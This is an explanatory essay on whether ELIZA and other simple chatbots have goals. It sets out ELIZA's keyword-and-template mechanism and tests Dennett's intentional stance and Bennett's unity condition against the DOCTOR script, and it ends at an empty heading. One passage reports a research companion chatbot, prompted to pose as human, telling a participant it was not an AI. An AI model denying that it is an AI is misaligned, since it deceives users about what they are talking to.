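# Whether Simple Chatbots Like ELIZA Have Goals, and the Intentional Stance Applied to Simple Programs

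## What ELIZA does and what is being asked

ELIZA is a computer program that holds typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the mid-1960s. ELIZA picks out a keyword in the user's input, rearranges the words around it by fixed rules, and prints the result. The keywords and rules are stored in a separate file called the script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who left most of the talking to the patient. Some of the people who typed to DOCTOR were hard to convince that no human was answering.

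People easily slip into describing such a program by its purposes, saying that it wants to hear about the user's mother or is trying to keep the user talking. Whether such descriptions can be true of a machine has long been disputed, and ELIZA is a good test case because anyone can read its whole mechanism. With a person, or with a language model (the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots), an argument about goals soon turns into an argument about what is going on inside. If two people know every rule ELIZA follows and still disagree about its goals, they must be disagreeing about what having a goal requires.

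### How ELIZA makes a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), the paper that introduced the program, describes how it uses keywords to choose a reply. The program reads the input from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary. Keywords have ranks, and the highest-ranked one normally controls the reply. In the DOCTOR script printed with the paper, "computer" has rank 50, "name" has 15 and "my" has 2, while "I" and "you" have no rank, which counts as zero. The ranks reflect guesses about which words are good clues. In "I know everybody laughed at me", a reply built on "I" would only echo the sentence. But people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind, so "everybody" outranks "I" and the program responds with a question about who that is.

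ELIZA uses punctuation to cut the input down to a single phrase. If it reaches a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it drops the rest of the text. If it hasn't found a keyword yet, it drops what came before. During the same scan, it swaps pronouns, changing "my" to "your", "me" to "you" and "you" to "I".

ELIZA then uses two kinds of rule to build its reply. A decomposition rule is a pattern that cuts the user's sentence into numbered parts. In Weizenbaum's notation, a 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and a word in the pattern stands for itself. A reassembly rule is a template for the reply, in which a number marks where one of those parts goes. A keyword can have several patterns, which the program tries in order, and each pattern has its own list of templates.

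Weizenbaum's own example was "It seems that you hate me". In the printed DOCTOR script, "you" is the only keyword in this sentence that has rules attached; "me" is in the dictionary only for the pronoun swap. The first pattern listed under "you" requires the words "I remind you of". The second requires "I are", which is what "you are" becomes because the swap doesn't change verbs. The sentence doesn't match either of these patterns, but it matches the third.

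| Stage | Text or rule |
|---|---|
| Input | IT SEEMS THAT YOU HATE ME |
| After the pronoun swap | IT SEEMS THAT I HATE YOU |
| Pattern that fits | (0 I 0 YOU) |
| Numbered parts | 1: IT SEEMS THAT; 2: I; 3: HATE; 4: YOU |
| Template | WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU |
| Printed reply | WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU |

ELIZA copies "hate" into its reply because the word stood between two pronouns. It doesn't use the word's meaning, and would have copied a nonsense word in the same place.

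This pattern has seven templates. The next time it fits an input, the program uses the second, and after the seventh it goes back to the first. This rotation produces some of the apparent variety in the conversation Weizenbaum published. When the user says that the program is not very aggressive, the reply begins WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM. Two inputs later, the user's "You are afraid of me" fits the same pattern, but the reply begins DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE because a counter has moved from one to two.

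If the input contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON or WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU. It can also return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program builds a second reply from the sentence and puts it in a queue. Later, if an input has no keyword and a counter is at the right value, it prints the oldest reply in the queue. Early in the published conversation, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Near the end she types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that this seemingly insightful reply is the only one in the conversation that draws on anything before the latest input, and that any other continuity is "entirely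 illusionary".

### What the program keeps between turns

Between replies, ELIZA keeps only its script, the queue of "my" sentences, the counter that governs the queue, and the number of the template it last used for each pattern that has matched an input. It discards the user's sentence after printing a reply.

None of this is an estimate of what the user believes or feels. Weizenbaum knew this and wanted to change it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), a history of the program, quotes his hope that ELIZA would eventually "build up a belief structure" of the user and use it to detect contradictions, but the 1966 program has nowhere to store one.

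It also keeps no record of whether a reply worked. If one user types "You understand me" and another types "You bore me", both sentences fit the pattern in the table, so both get the next template in the rotation and the counter moves on by one. Compliments and complaints don't change how likely a template is to be used again. If the user leaves, nothing in the program changes, and it waits for the next line as it would during a pause.

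### What the recovered code changes

For about fifty years almost nobody had seen Weizenbaum's own code, and people knew ELIZA from imitations in other programming languages. In 2021 Shrager and an MIT archivist, Myles Crowley, found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. The program is 411 lines long, according to Software Heritage's online exhibit *ELIZA*. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094, the machine it was written for, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). The printed program differs slightly from the one in the 1966 paper. For example, it cannot try a lower-ranked keyword when the top one produces no reply. With a corrected copy of the published script, it still reproduced the published conversation except for the replies to two inputs, which is good evidence that the paper describes a working program and not an idealised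 one.

The code also settles some details that the paper left vague or got wrong. According to the paper, the program chooses at random among the templates for its queue of "my" sentences. Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, found that the choice depends on a calculation over the last word of the input, and that the code also specifies how the counter works. Neither involves chance, so given the same script and the same inputs in the same order, ELIZA will return to the boyfriend at the same moment every time.

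Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) also report that the code treats the word "but" like a comma or a full stop. This explains an odd reply in the published conversation. When the user types that the program is not very aggressive "but I think you don't want me to notice that", the program deletes the second half, where the user credits it with a desire, before replying to the first.

Berry and colleagues wrote that piece to introduce their book, *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), which argues that the familiar picture of ELIZA as a simple pattern-matching therapist is too narrow. They count at least five versions of the program, dating from 1965 to after 1968. The archive also holds traces of scripts other than DOCTOR, including ARITHM, which taught mathematics, YAPYAP, which was used for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital, and a parody of Richard Nixon. Teachers at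 MIT and Harvard used later versions, which could run several scripts at once and pass information between them.

ELIZA is the program, and DOCTOR is the script that makes it act as a therapist. Loading another script removes the therapist, so if any part of the system has the goal of drawing out a patient, that goal came from the script. The version Weizenbaum described in 1967 could also keep track of a topic, which the 1966 program could not. After the user had offered a reason, it treated "maybe" as a "no" and asked for a better reason; after a complaint about pain, it treated the same word as a "yes". But it was still recording what the conversation was about, not how well the user received a reply. Nobody can check what the most advanced versions stored, because their source code is lost.

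The recovered program also has an editing mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions. If the user types a plus sign, the program prints PLEASE INSTRUCT ME and accepts commands that add a rule, replace a template, change a keyword's rank or display the rules. The user can then go back to the conversation, and can save the altered script. Because a "teacher" could improve the program in this way, Weizenbaum named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess.

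A session that Lane and colleagues printed shows that ELIZA's editing mode lets a person change the script but doesn't let the program learn by itself. The person at the keyboard adds a rule so that any line beginning with "hi" gets a reply beginning with "goodbye". They then try "hi to all my friends", and the program answers YOUR FRIENDS, because "my" outranks "hi". The person notices that this is wrong, works out the cause, raises the rank of "hi" to 9 and tries again, and now the right reply appears. The program changed because of a failure, but the person noticed and diagnosed that failure, using their own standard for what counted as a bad answer. If they had ignored it, the rule would have stayed as it was. To learn by itself, ELIZA would need a signal within the program that differed between good and bad replies, and a procedure that altered the rules in response, and the editing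 mode supplies neither.

### Weizenbaum's purpose and the program's

Weizenbaum had purposes when he wrote ELIZA, but Shrager argues that building a chatbot was never one of them. On this reading, ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints, and DOCTOR was a demonstration that grew beyond what he intended. The evidence is the title of the 1966 paper, which describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and an unpublished outline of experiments on misunderstanding found in the archive. Shrager's account is a reconstruction, and Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, but the paper does propose studies of this kind.

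DOCTOR had a narrower purpose. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that one of its principal aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing misunderstandings. The safest reading is that he was describing what he designed the script to do, as a corkscrew is designed to open bottles, even though his wording attributes the aim to the program. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether a designer's aim can ever become the program's own.

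Presenting ELIZA as a therapist helped conceal its lack of understanding. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has a reason for saying it, not that he or she has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum added that the speaker makes this assumption, and that whether it is realistic is "an altogether separate question".

### Goals, intentions and consciousness

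That separate question includes several that people who argue about ELIZA often treat as one: whether it is conscious, whether it has goals, and whether it has intentions.

Consciousness, in the sense of having subjective experience, is the easiest to set aside. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) weighed the evidence for it in humans, chickens, the language models of 2024 and ELIZA. Their model combines 13 views about what consciousness depends on with 206 indicators, which range from being built of carbon compounds to having internal representations of oneself. Every system starts with a 1/6 prior probability of being conscious, which the indicators raise or lower. They lowered ELIZA's on all 13 views. The highest result was 0.03, on a view that ties consciousness to recursive loops of processing, and the combined figure was 0.006,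 compared with 0.08 for the language models and 0.85 for humans. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking these numbers at face value, because they depend heavily on the prior, which they chose partly to make the differences easy to see. They also filled in ELIZA's indicators themselves instead of surveying outside experts. Still, the direction of the result held when they changed the prior, and better data seems unlikely to reverse it.

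Someone can accept all this and still think that ELIZA has goals. Many people would say that a chess program is trying to win without supposing that it feels anything. Having goals and being conscious are also distinct in the model. On one of its 13 views, goal-directed control of a body is evidence of consciousness, and counting it as evidence would have little point if the two were the same thing.

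A belief is a state that represents how things are, and a desire is a state that represents how its owner would have them be. Together they explain action. For example, someone goes to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there. A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about. This definition is deliberately loose, because the dispute is over what "directed at" requires. An intention is stronger, because it commits its owner to bringing something about and guides what they do next. I may want both to finish a novel tonight and to get up early, but once I intend to get up early I have settled the matter, and I set an alarm and put the book down. An agent is something that acts for goals of its own, and accounts differ over how much that takes. A system could have goals without intentions, so showing that it lacks intentions would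 not show that it lacks goals.

Philosophers often test these words on a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below, for example, 20 degrees and off again when the room is warm enough. Few people think it literally wants anything, but its setting works a little like a desire and its sensor reading a little like a belief. The sensor measures the temperature that the heating changes, so what the thermostat does next depends on how far the room still is from 20 degrees. ELIZA's behavior is far more impressive, but it is hard to say which part of the program would correspond to the setting or the reading. The DOCTOR script may exist to keep people talking, but no line of it represents a continuing conversation, and nothing measures how close the current one is to ending. Anyone who attributes goals to ELIZA because it converses well has to explain why that should count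 for more than the thermostat's single, modest connection to the room's temperature.

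## The intentional stance and what it predicts about ELIZA

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, predicting what it will do, and checking the predictions. He thought that if they come true reliably and over a wide enough range, the machine has beliefs and desires. Nothing further has to be discovered, such as a desire inside the machine. We can check predictions about ELIZA against its script.

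### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with the example of a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would predict the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. This is hopeless in practice, although it is the right stance for predicting what a flooded computer will do. From the design stance, the player would assume that the machine works as designed and follow its program step by step. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has information about the board and the goal of winning, works out its best available move, and expects it to make that move.

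Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance while playing against a chess computer, the design stance while rewriting its program, and the physical stance while repairing its hardware. He also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict it. He did not say that the chess computer really had beliefs.

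Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the much stronger claim that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously". Each of us is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. On the 1971 wording, ELIZA could be an intentional system for a trusting user and not for Weizenbaum, but on the 1981 wording at least one of them is wrong about whether it is one.

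The stance has rules that stop people from inventing a desire to explain whatever they have just seen. We first attribute to the system the beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available to it through experience. We then attribute the desires it ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and extend to whatever they believe will help them get those things. We assume the system is perfectly rational and lower that estimate when its performance reveals flaws. False beliefs and self-destructive desires require a special explanation of how they arose.

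Even with these rules, the stance seems to apply to everything. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we suppose that it is fully rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to remain there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, however, the stance often gives predictions that we could get in no other practical way.

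The word "practical" makes this sound like a fact about our own limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, and asked whether we would then have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Only a description of what people believe and want picks out that pattern.

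John Searle objected to the intentional stance on the grounds that a program could behave perfectly and still understand nothing. But ELIZA behaves far from perfectly, so it may fail even by Dennett's standard.

### What a thermostat believes

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, but he thought it too generous to credit it with beliefs about heat or boilers. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Strictly, it can believe only that some unspecified quantity is too high or too low. Its states are about the temperature of this room only because it is connected to one sensor and one boiler here.

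He then imagined adding to those connections by giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that it can be told when someone is cold, and enough geography to conclude that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives the device's internal states more functions and reduces the number of other jobs it could do. Eventually nobody could move it to a water tank without rebuilding it, and only one interpretation of its states would make practical sense. At that point, Dennett said, it has beliefs about heat and about that particular room. He saw only differences of degree along the way, with no "magic moment", though the overall difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous.

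In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ascribed three possible beliefs and one goal to a simple thermostat. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on. McCarthy admitted that he chose the example partly to provoke people who thought it was sloppy to talk about machines this way.

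McCarthy separated two questions that Dennett tends to treat as one. Ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy considered the benefit modest for a thermostat, because engineers understand thermostats perfectly well without such ascriptions. The one advantage is that the same three beliefs and one goal describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

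He added criteria for choosing between rival ascriptions. A machine's beliefs should change for a reason, such as new input, and its actions should tend to achieve its goals given those beliefs. We should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to account for the behaviour, so we ascribe none to a stone. We should count a machine's assertions among its beliefs unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.

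ELIZA has a much larger vocabulary than a thermostat but is less tied to any particular subject. Weizenbaum pointed out that, "seen in the coldest possible light", it is a processor that translates one set of expressions into another. Scripts already existed in Welsh and German, and in principle the input could be algebra problems and the output machine code for solving them. ELIZA can therefore be moved to a new job as easily as Dennett's stripped-down thermostat. The best candidate for a belief is an entry in its queue of "my" sentences. Someone following McCarthy might reasonably say that the program believes the user mentioned a boyfriend. Finding a goal is harder and requires looking at ELIZA's replies.

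### Five inputs to DOCTOR

Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, but we can't work these out from ELIZA's needs because it has none. A trusting user might say that ELIZA wants to understand them, while a suspicious user might say that it wants to pass as human. Weizenbaum gave the script an aim similar to the second, which was to conceal its misunderstandings.

The table compares both descriptions with the printed DOCTOR script. Each row starts with a freshly loaded program, so every list of templates begins at the top. Readers can check the replies with *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, by anthay, which runs the original script.

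| Input | If it wants to understand me | If it wants to pass as human | What the script does | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am unhappy | Sympathy, or a question about why | The same | "I am" followed by a word on a list of sad words | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY |
| Glorp frimble | Asks what I mean | Asks what I mean | No keyword, so the first stock remark | I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY |
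| I am not married; then: My wife hates me | Asks how both can be true | Notices, as a person would | "My" followed by a family word | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY |
| Sorry (five times) | Asks what is wrong | Grows puzzled or impatient | Four templates in order, then the first again | Fourth: I'VE TOLD YOU THAT APOLOGIES ARE NOT REQUIRED. Fifth: PLEASE DON'T APOLOGIZE |
| You are a machine | Asks why I think so | Denies it or changes the subject | "Machine" outranks "you" | DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU |

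Both intentional descriptions predict these replies better than one might expect. The program responds to unhappiness with an expression of sympathy and to nonsense with an expression of confusion. Its reply to the fourth apology seems impatient, and its reply about computers could pass for a skilful evasion. The only outright failure is on the contradiction. Weizenbaum used almost the same case, a man who says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, to show what a better ELIZA should notice. By Dennett's rule, a program that wants to understand its user should believe he is unmarried once he says so. DOCTOR would have given the same reply to the second sentence if the user had first said he was married, or had said nothing before it.

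Small changes to the inputs show that most of the successes are coincidences. "The funeral is tomorrow" is a clear sentence, but it also gets I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY because it contains no keyword either. When the nonsense word follows "I am", ELIZA instead replies IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE GLORP THAT YOU CAME TO ME. "I am not unhappy" gets I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY, because the pattern allows any words between "I am" and the sad word.

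The idea that the program is trying to pass as human also predicts its replies poorly. "My computer is broken" gets DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU, the same reply the accusation got, so the apparent evasion had nothing to do with being accused. If a user types "You are human", a program with that goal should accept the statement and move on, but DOCTOR prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM HUMAN.

Dennett observed that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our view of what he knew (he didn't hear, he doesn't speak English), then of how much weight he gives his goals, and only then doubt his rationality. A user can save the intentional description of DOCTOR in the same way, by supposing that it missed the "not" or forgot that the man was unmarried. Each excuse explains one reply but doesn't help predict the next, unless the user turns it into a general rule, such as "it never hears the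 word 'not'". Even that rule fails, because DOCTOR answers "You are not human" with WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT HUMAN. A user who keeps correcting the rules will end up with a rough copy of the script, and will by then have moved to the design stance. Dennett expected people to make this move when someone proves too unpredictable from the intentional stance.

The stockbroker example explains why so many excuses are needed. Many different movements count as ordering the same shares, and the market responds to all of them alike. A listener would likewise learn the same thing from "Sorry" and "I am sorry," but DOCTOR answers the first with PLEASE DON'T APOLOGIZE and the second with IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE SORRY THAT YOU CAME TO ME. A description in terms of beliefs and desires groups inputs by what a listener would learn from them, which only sometimes matches DOCTOR's grouping by the words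 they contain.

The intentional stance predicts ELIZA's replies often enough to help a user who has never seen the script. If she thinks of DOCTOR as a therapist who wants her to talk, she will expect it to ask about her family when she mentions her mother, and to ask for a particular person when she says that everybody hates her. She will usually be right, and she could not have made these predictions by examining the typewriter. She can't foresee the exact wording, but Dennett didn't expect the stance to predict a politician's exact words either, only which side he will take.

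ELIZA therefore differs from the lectern, but most of the predictive success comes from the therapist's *role*, and the desire adds little. "It prints the sort of thing a Rogerian therapist would say" predicts the same questions without mentioning wants, and it is a design-stance description, because Weizenbaum designed the script to imitate such a therapist. The point that favoured talk of beliefs for McCarthy's thermostat also counts against talk of wants for ELIZA. Talk of beliefs was useful there because it described what thermostats with different mechanisms have in common. ELIZA has had different mechanisms too. Shrager recounts that Bernie Cosell wrote an imitation in the language Lisp soon after the 1966 paper, and that it spread across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. But Cosell's program shared the published algorithm and script with Weizenbaum's, and we can already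 predict from these what both will print. Jonathan Bennett's stricter rule, the unity condition, would forbid talk of wants here for much the same reason, since a single mechanism covers all the cases.

By Dennett's standard, the intentional stance works a little on ELIZA, for some users and some inputs, but its predictions are neither reliable nor numerous. He accepted that it works a little on many things, including lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". The stance works much better on a thermostat, within its tiny range. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" still predicts what a working thermostat will do when someone opens a window or the night turns cold.

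### Why people see a mind in it anyway

Users were hard to persuade that ELIZA was not human, even though the intentional stance predicts its behavior poorly. A user can attribute a mind to a program without trying to use that attribution to predict its replies, and people typing to DOCTOR were not writing down such predictions.

Weizenbaum thought that people want to feel heard, and that they protect that feeling by crediting the other party with knowledge, insight and reasoning. He called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". An odd reply may at first make the other party seem deeper, but if the speaker's excuses for such replies become too large and start to contradict one another, the speaker can decide that the other party is not so clever after all. In the best-known story about ELIZA's users, Weizenbaum told his secretary that he could read the logs of all the conversations,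 and she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy. The story is second-hand, from a retelling by Richard Wallace that Seton Hill University quotes on its page about the program. If the story is accurate, it shows that she had typed, as people also do in diaries, things she considered private.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls this tendency the "ELIZA effect", Douglas Hofstadter's term for attributing to a system that uses language much more complicated abilities than it has. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such attributions can come from the observer's own habits of interpretation and need not reflect anything in the system. They also discuss a claim by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of talking to an agent soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with language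 models. The claim about ELIZA fits the table, where a few well-chosen inputs are enough to spoil the impression. But Freire and colleagues answer that an impression is not more accurate just because it lasts longer.

Learning how a program works can also make observers less willing to consider it intelligent. Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by saying that once someone explains a program's inner workings, "its magic crumbles away", and the onlooker moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Alan Turing had noticed the same thing in a 1948 report, quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), where he wrote that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict. This should make us careful about dismissing ELIZA merely because we can read its rules. Dennett's Martians could explain us completely,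 and we would still have beliefs. Disappointment at learning how ELIZA works is not evidence either way, so the case against it having goals has to rest on how badly attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour.

People see goals even where there is no conversation. Heider and Simmel, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), had students at Smith College watch a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, they asked the first group of 34 to "write down what happened". Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and the rest saw animate beings, usually people. Of the 1944 descriptions collected in UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% made the big triangle an aggressor or a bully, and 75% made the circle timid or frightened. In a sense the viewers had detected something,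 since the film contains regular patterns of movement that look like chasing and fleeing. But the film runs the same way every time, and neither triangle can do anything to catch the circle. People can agree on a goal, and even guess the next scene correctly, when the only goals involved belong to the people who made the film.

### ELIZA in the Turing test

A more recent experiment measured how often ELIZA passes for a person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes messaging a human and a machine at once on a split screen, then chose which was the human. The machine was either one of several language models or a Python version of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could recognise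 a weak opponent.

Interrogators picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, over the real person in 31 of 133 games (23%). The rate was 20 of 73 among the Prolific workers and 11 of 60 among the undergraduates. Guessing would have given 50%, so the interrogators could clearly tell the difference, though not every time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a similar figure from an earlier test, in which judges talked to one partner at a time and called ELIZA human 22% of the time. They called real people human only 67% of the time, so a verdict of "human" is at best a rough measure.

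Many interrogators in the 2025 test chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote "they were sarcastic", and another, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In one game the real person was so unpleasant that the interrogator chose ELIZA with 87% confidence, commenting "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". People in 1966 had credited DOCTOR with a mind because it seemed to listen. The script still had the same kind of rules in 2025, but modern chatbots had led people to expect politeness from machines, so some took its apparent rudeness as a sign that it was human.

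The experiment also gives a direct reason not to infer a goal from ELIZA's score. The experimenters told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, in its prompt that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. ELIZA has nothing equivalent to that instruction, yet GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, with interrogators choosing it 21% of the time. Some of ELIZA's success is also due to the experimenters, who delayed its messages to imitate the time a person needs to read and type.

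### A chatbot with instructions to be curious

With a present-day chatbot, the attribution can last for weeks. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called "Day" on commercial language models and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month, for about 75 hours in total. Before each session, one model read the whole chat history and wrote a profile of the user, a strategy and a set of goals for the conversation. A second model received these with every message. In some sessions the strategy was to stay on a topic and keep asking about it. In others it was to change topics freely, with a prompt for Day to "get bored" and to want to learn new things about the person.

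The participants described the first version as "pushy" and the second as spontaneous, and one said of Day, "It has a mind of its own". When Yun and colleagues later showed them the strategies and goals behind the conversations, some felt empowered and others felt disenchanted.

Day, unlike ELIZA, had a prompt that instructed it to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it was not an AI. The description "it is trying to pass as human" would have predicted that reply, and it matched the instruction in Day's prompt. The same description also predicted a reply from DOCTOR, but that reply resulted from the rank of the word "machine". The participants were therefore partly right to sense an agenda, although it originated with the researchers and the planning model.

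We still can't tell from users' impressions whether Day had goals of its own. Yun and colleagues studied how people experience a chatbot's agency, and say their question is not whether it truly "has a mind". Day also had a strategy in its prompt at every turn, so to find out whether users can detect a goal, one would need to compare Day with an equally fluent chatbot that had no strategy, and see whether people still said the second chatbot had a mind of its own.

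*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) varied the traits of users simulated by language models and the style of the assistant they talked to. Nine of thirteen user traits, especially a need for relationships, increased how much mind the users attributed to the assistant, while the assistant's style made no difference. Because the users were simulated, this is weak evidence about people, but it agrees with Weizenbaum's observation that people who look for a mind in a conversation with a chatbot supply much of it themselves.

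## Whether a useful description is enough

A short argument leads from Dennett's standard to goals in simple programs:

1. If attributing goals to a system is a useful way to predict its behaviour, the system has those goals.
2. Attributing goals is a useful way to predict the behaviour of some simple programs.
3. So some simple programs have goals.

The conclusion follows only if "useful" means the same thing in both premises. Suppose a description is useful whenever it helps someone who has nothing better to go on. Then it is useful to describe DOCTOR as having goals, but it is also useful to describe lightning that way, and hardly anyone thinks lightning has goals. Dennett's own definition was stricter. It counts some computers as intentional systems because we can predict their behaviour, "and most efficiently" predict it, by treating them as rational (quoted in Stich (2011), *Dennett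 on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s). The stricter definition makes the first premise more believable, but it rules out most of the examples that the second premise needs. "It switches on below 20 degrees" is as short as any account of what a thermostat wants, and DOCTOR's script predicts its every reply. Chess computers still meet the definition, but they aren't simple programs, and the intentional stance saves less work the simpler a program is.

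It is also doubtful that usefulness, even in the strict sense, is enough for a program to have goals. A philosopher who agreed with Dennett on most things made the most detailed proposal about what else is required.

### The unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that explaining an animal's movements by its wants brings out groupings that chemistry would miss, even if chemistry could explain each movement more precisely. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different sights and smells, and physiology is unlikely to find anything that these episodes share with each other but not with the rest of its behaviour. Someone who knows that the animal wants food can still predict that it will go after a rabbit in some way. One could instead defend such explanations by saying that we don't know the chemistry, or that they need no justification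 because we are free to look at the animal however we like. Bennett thinks much of Dennett's writing sounds like the second defence.

Bennett turns this into a rule, the unity condition. We may speak of beliefs and wants only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

His example of failure is a water animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The movement may well feed the animal, but a single link between one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement covers every case. Saying that the animal wants food adds no cases to those the link already covers and predicts nothing new.

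We are justified in saying that an animal wants food only if both the situations it responds to and the movements it makes vary. The situations might differ in smell, sound and appearance, and have in common only that the animal could do something to get food. The movements might include running, swimming and climbing, and have in common only that they get it food. Bennett then loosens the rule to allow for mistakes. The situation need only resemble those in which food is available, and the movement need only be one that would probably have worked there. We can justifiably mention food because we can't describe either group without it.

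Bennett presents this as a matter of degree, but he thinks thermostats don't qualify at all. He adds that this isn't because they are artefacts. Dennett sometimes came close to this view. Bennett quotes him as saying that finding a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account".

The rule is easy to apply to DOCTOR's expressions of sympathy. If the program wanted to comfort unhappy people, the inputs that get I AM SORRY TO HEAR should have the user's unhappiness in common. But "I am not unhappy" gets that reply, while "I am miserable" gets IS IT BECAUSE YOU ARE MISERABLE THAT YOU CAME TO ME, because "miserable" isn't on the script's list of sad words. The inputs that get the sympathetic reply are exactly those with "I am" followed by a listed word, so this case is like the tentacles.

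### Many rules, one procedure

DOCTOR has dozens of keywords, though, while the water animal had one link. Someone who thinks ELIZA has goals could say that all these rules belong together because their replies tend to keep the user talking.

The fact that one procedure produces every reply doesn't show that ELIZA lacks a goal. A computer's processor repeats one basic cycle whatever program it is running, so by that reasoning no program could ever have a goal. Bennett's rule doesn't have that consequence, because it requires a rival explanation to distinguish the animal's food-seeking episodes from everything else it does. ELIZA's procedure ran the arithmetic script as well as DOCTOR, so it doesn't pick out anything specific to therapy.

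A better reason to deny DOCTOR the goal of keeping the conversation going is that it answers every line, whether or not the conversation is at risk of ending. Bennett's animal acts when food is available, so its goal helps to explain when it acts and what it does. A program with DOCTOR's supposed goal should treat a user's "Goodbye" as a special case, but DOCTOR answers it with a stock remark, as it does nonsense.

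The supposed goal does help with one kind of prediction. Someone who has seen DOCTOR's questions about mothers and computers might guess that it also includes one about dreams, and it does. Bennett discusses a similar inference about animals, asking what entitles us to expect that an animal we have seen run and climb for food will now dig for it. He gives two possible grounds. Evolution may have preserved the animal's mechanisms because they got food, or the animal may have learned from experience which movements bring food. Neither applies to DOCTOR. Bennett sets aside special creation, though he remarks that one form of it "would do the job", and DOCTOR did have a creator. Its rules suit conversation because Weizenbaum chose them for that purpose, so the guess about dreams is a guess about what Weizenbaum would have thought of.

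### The monkey and the leopard

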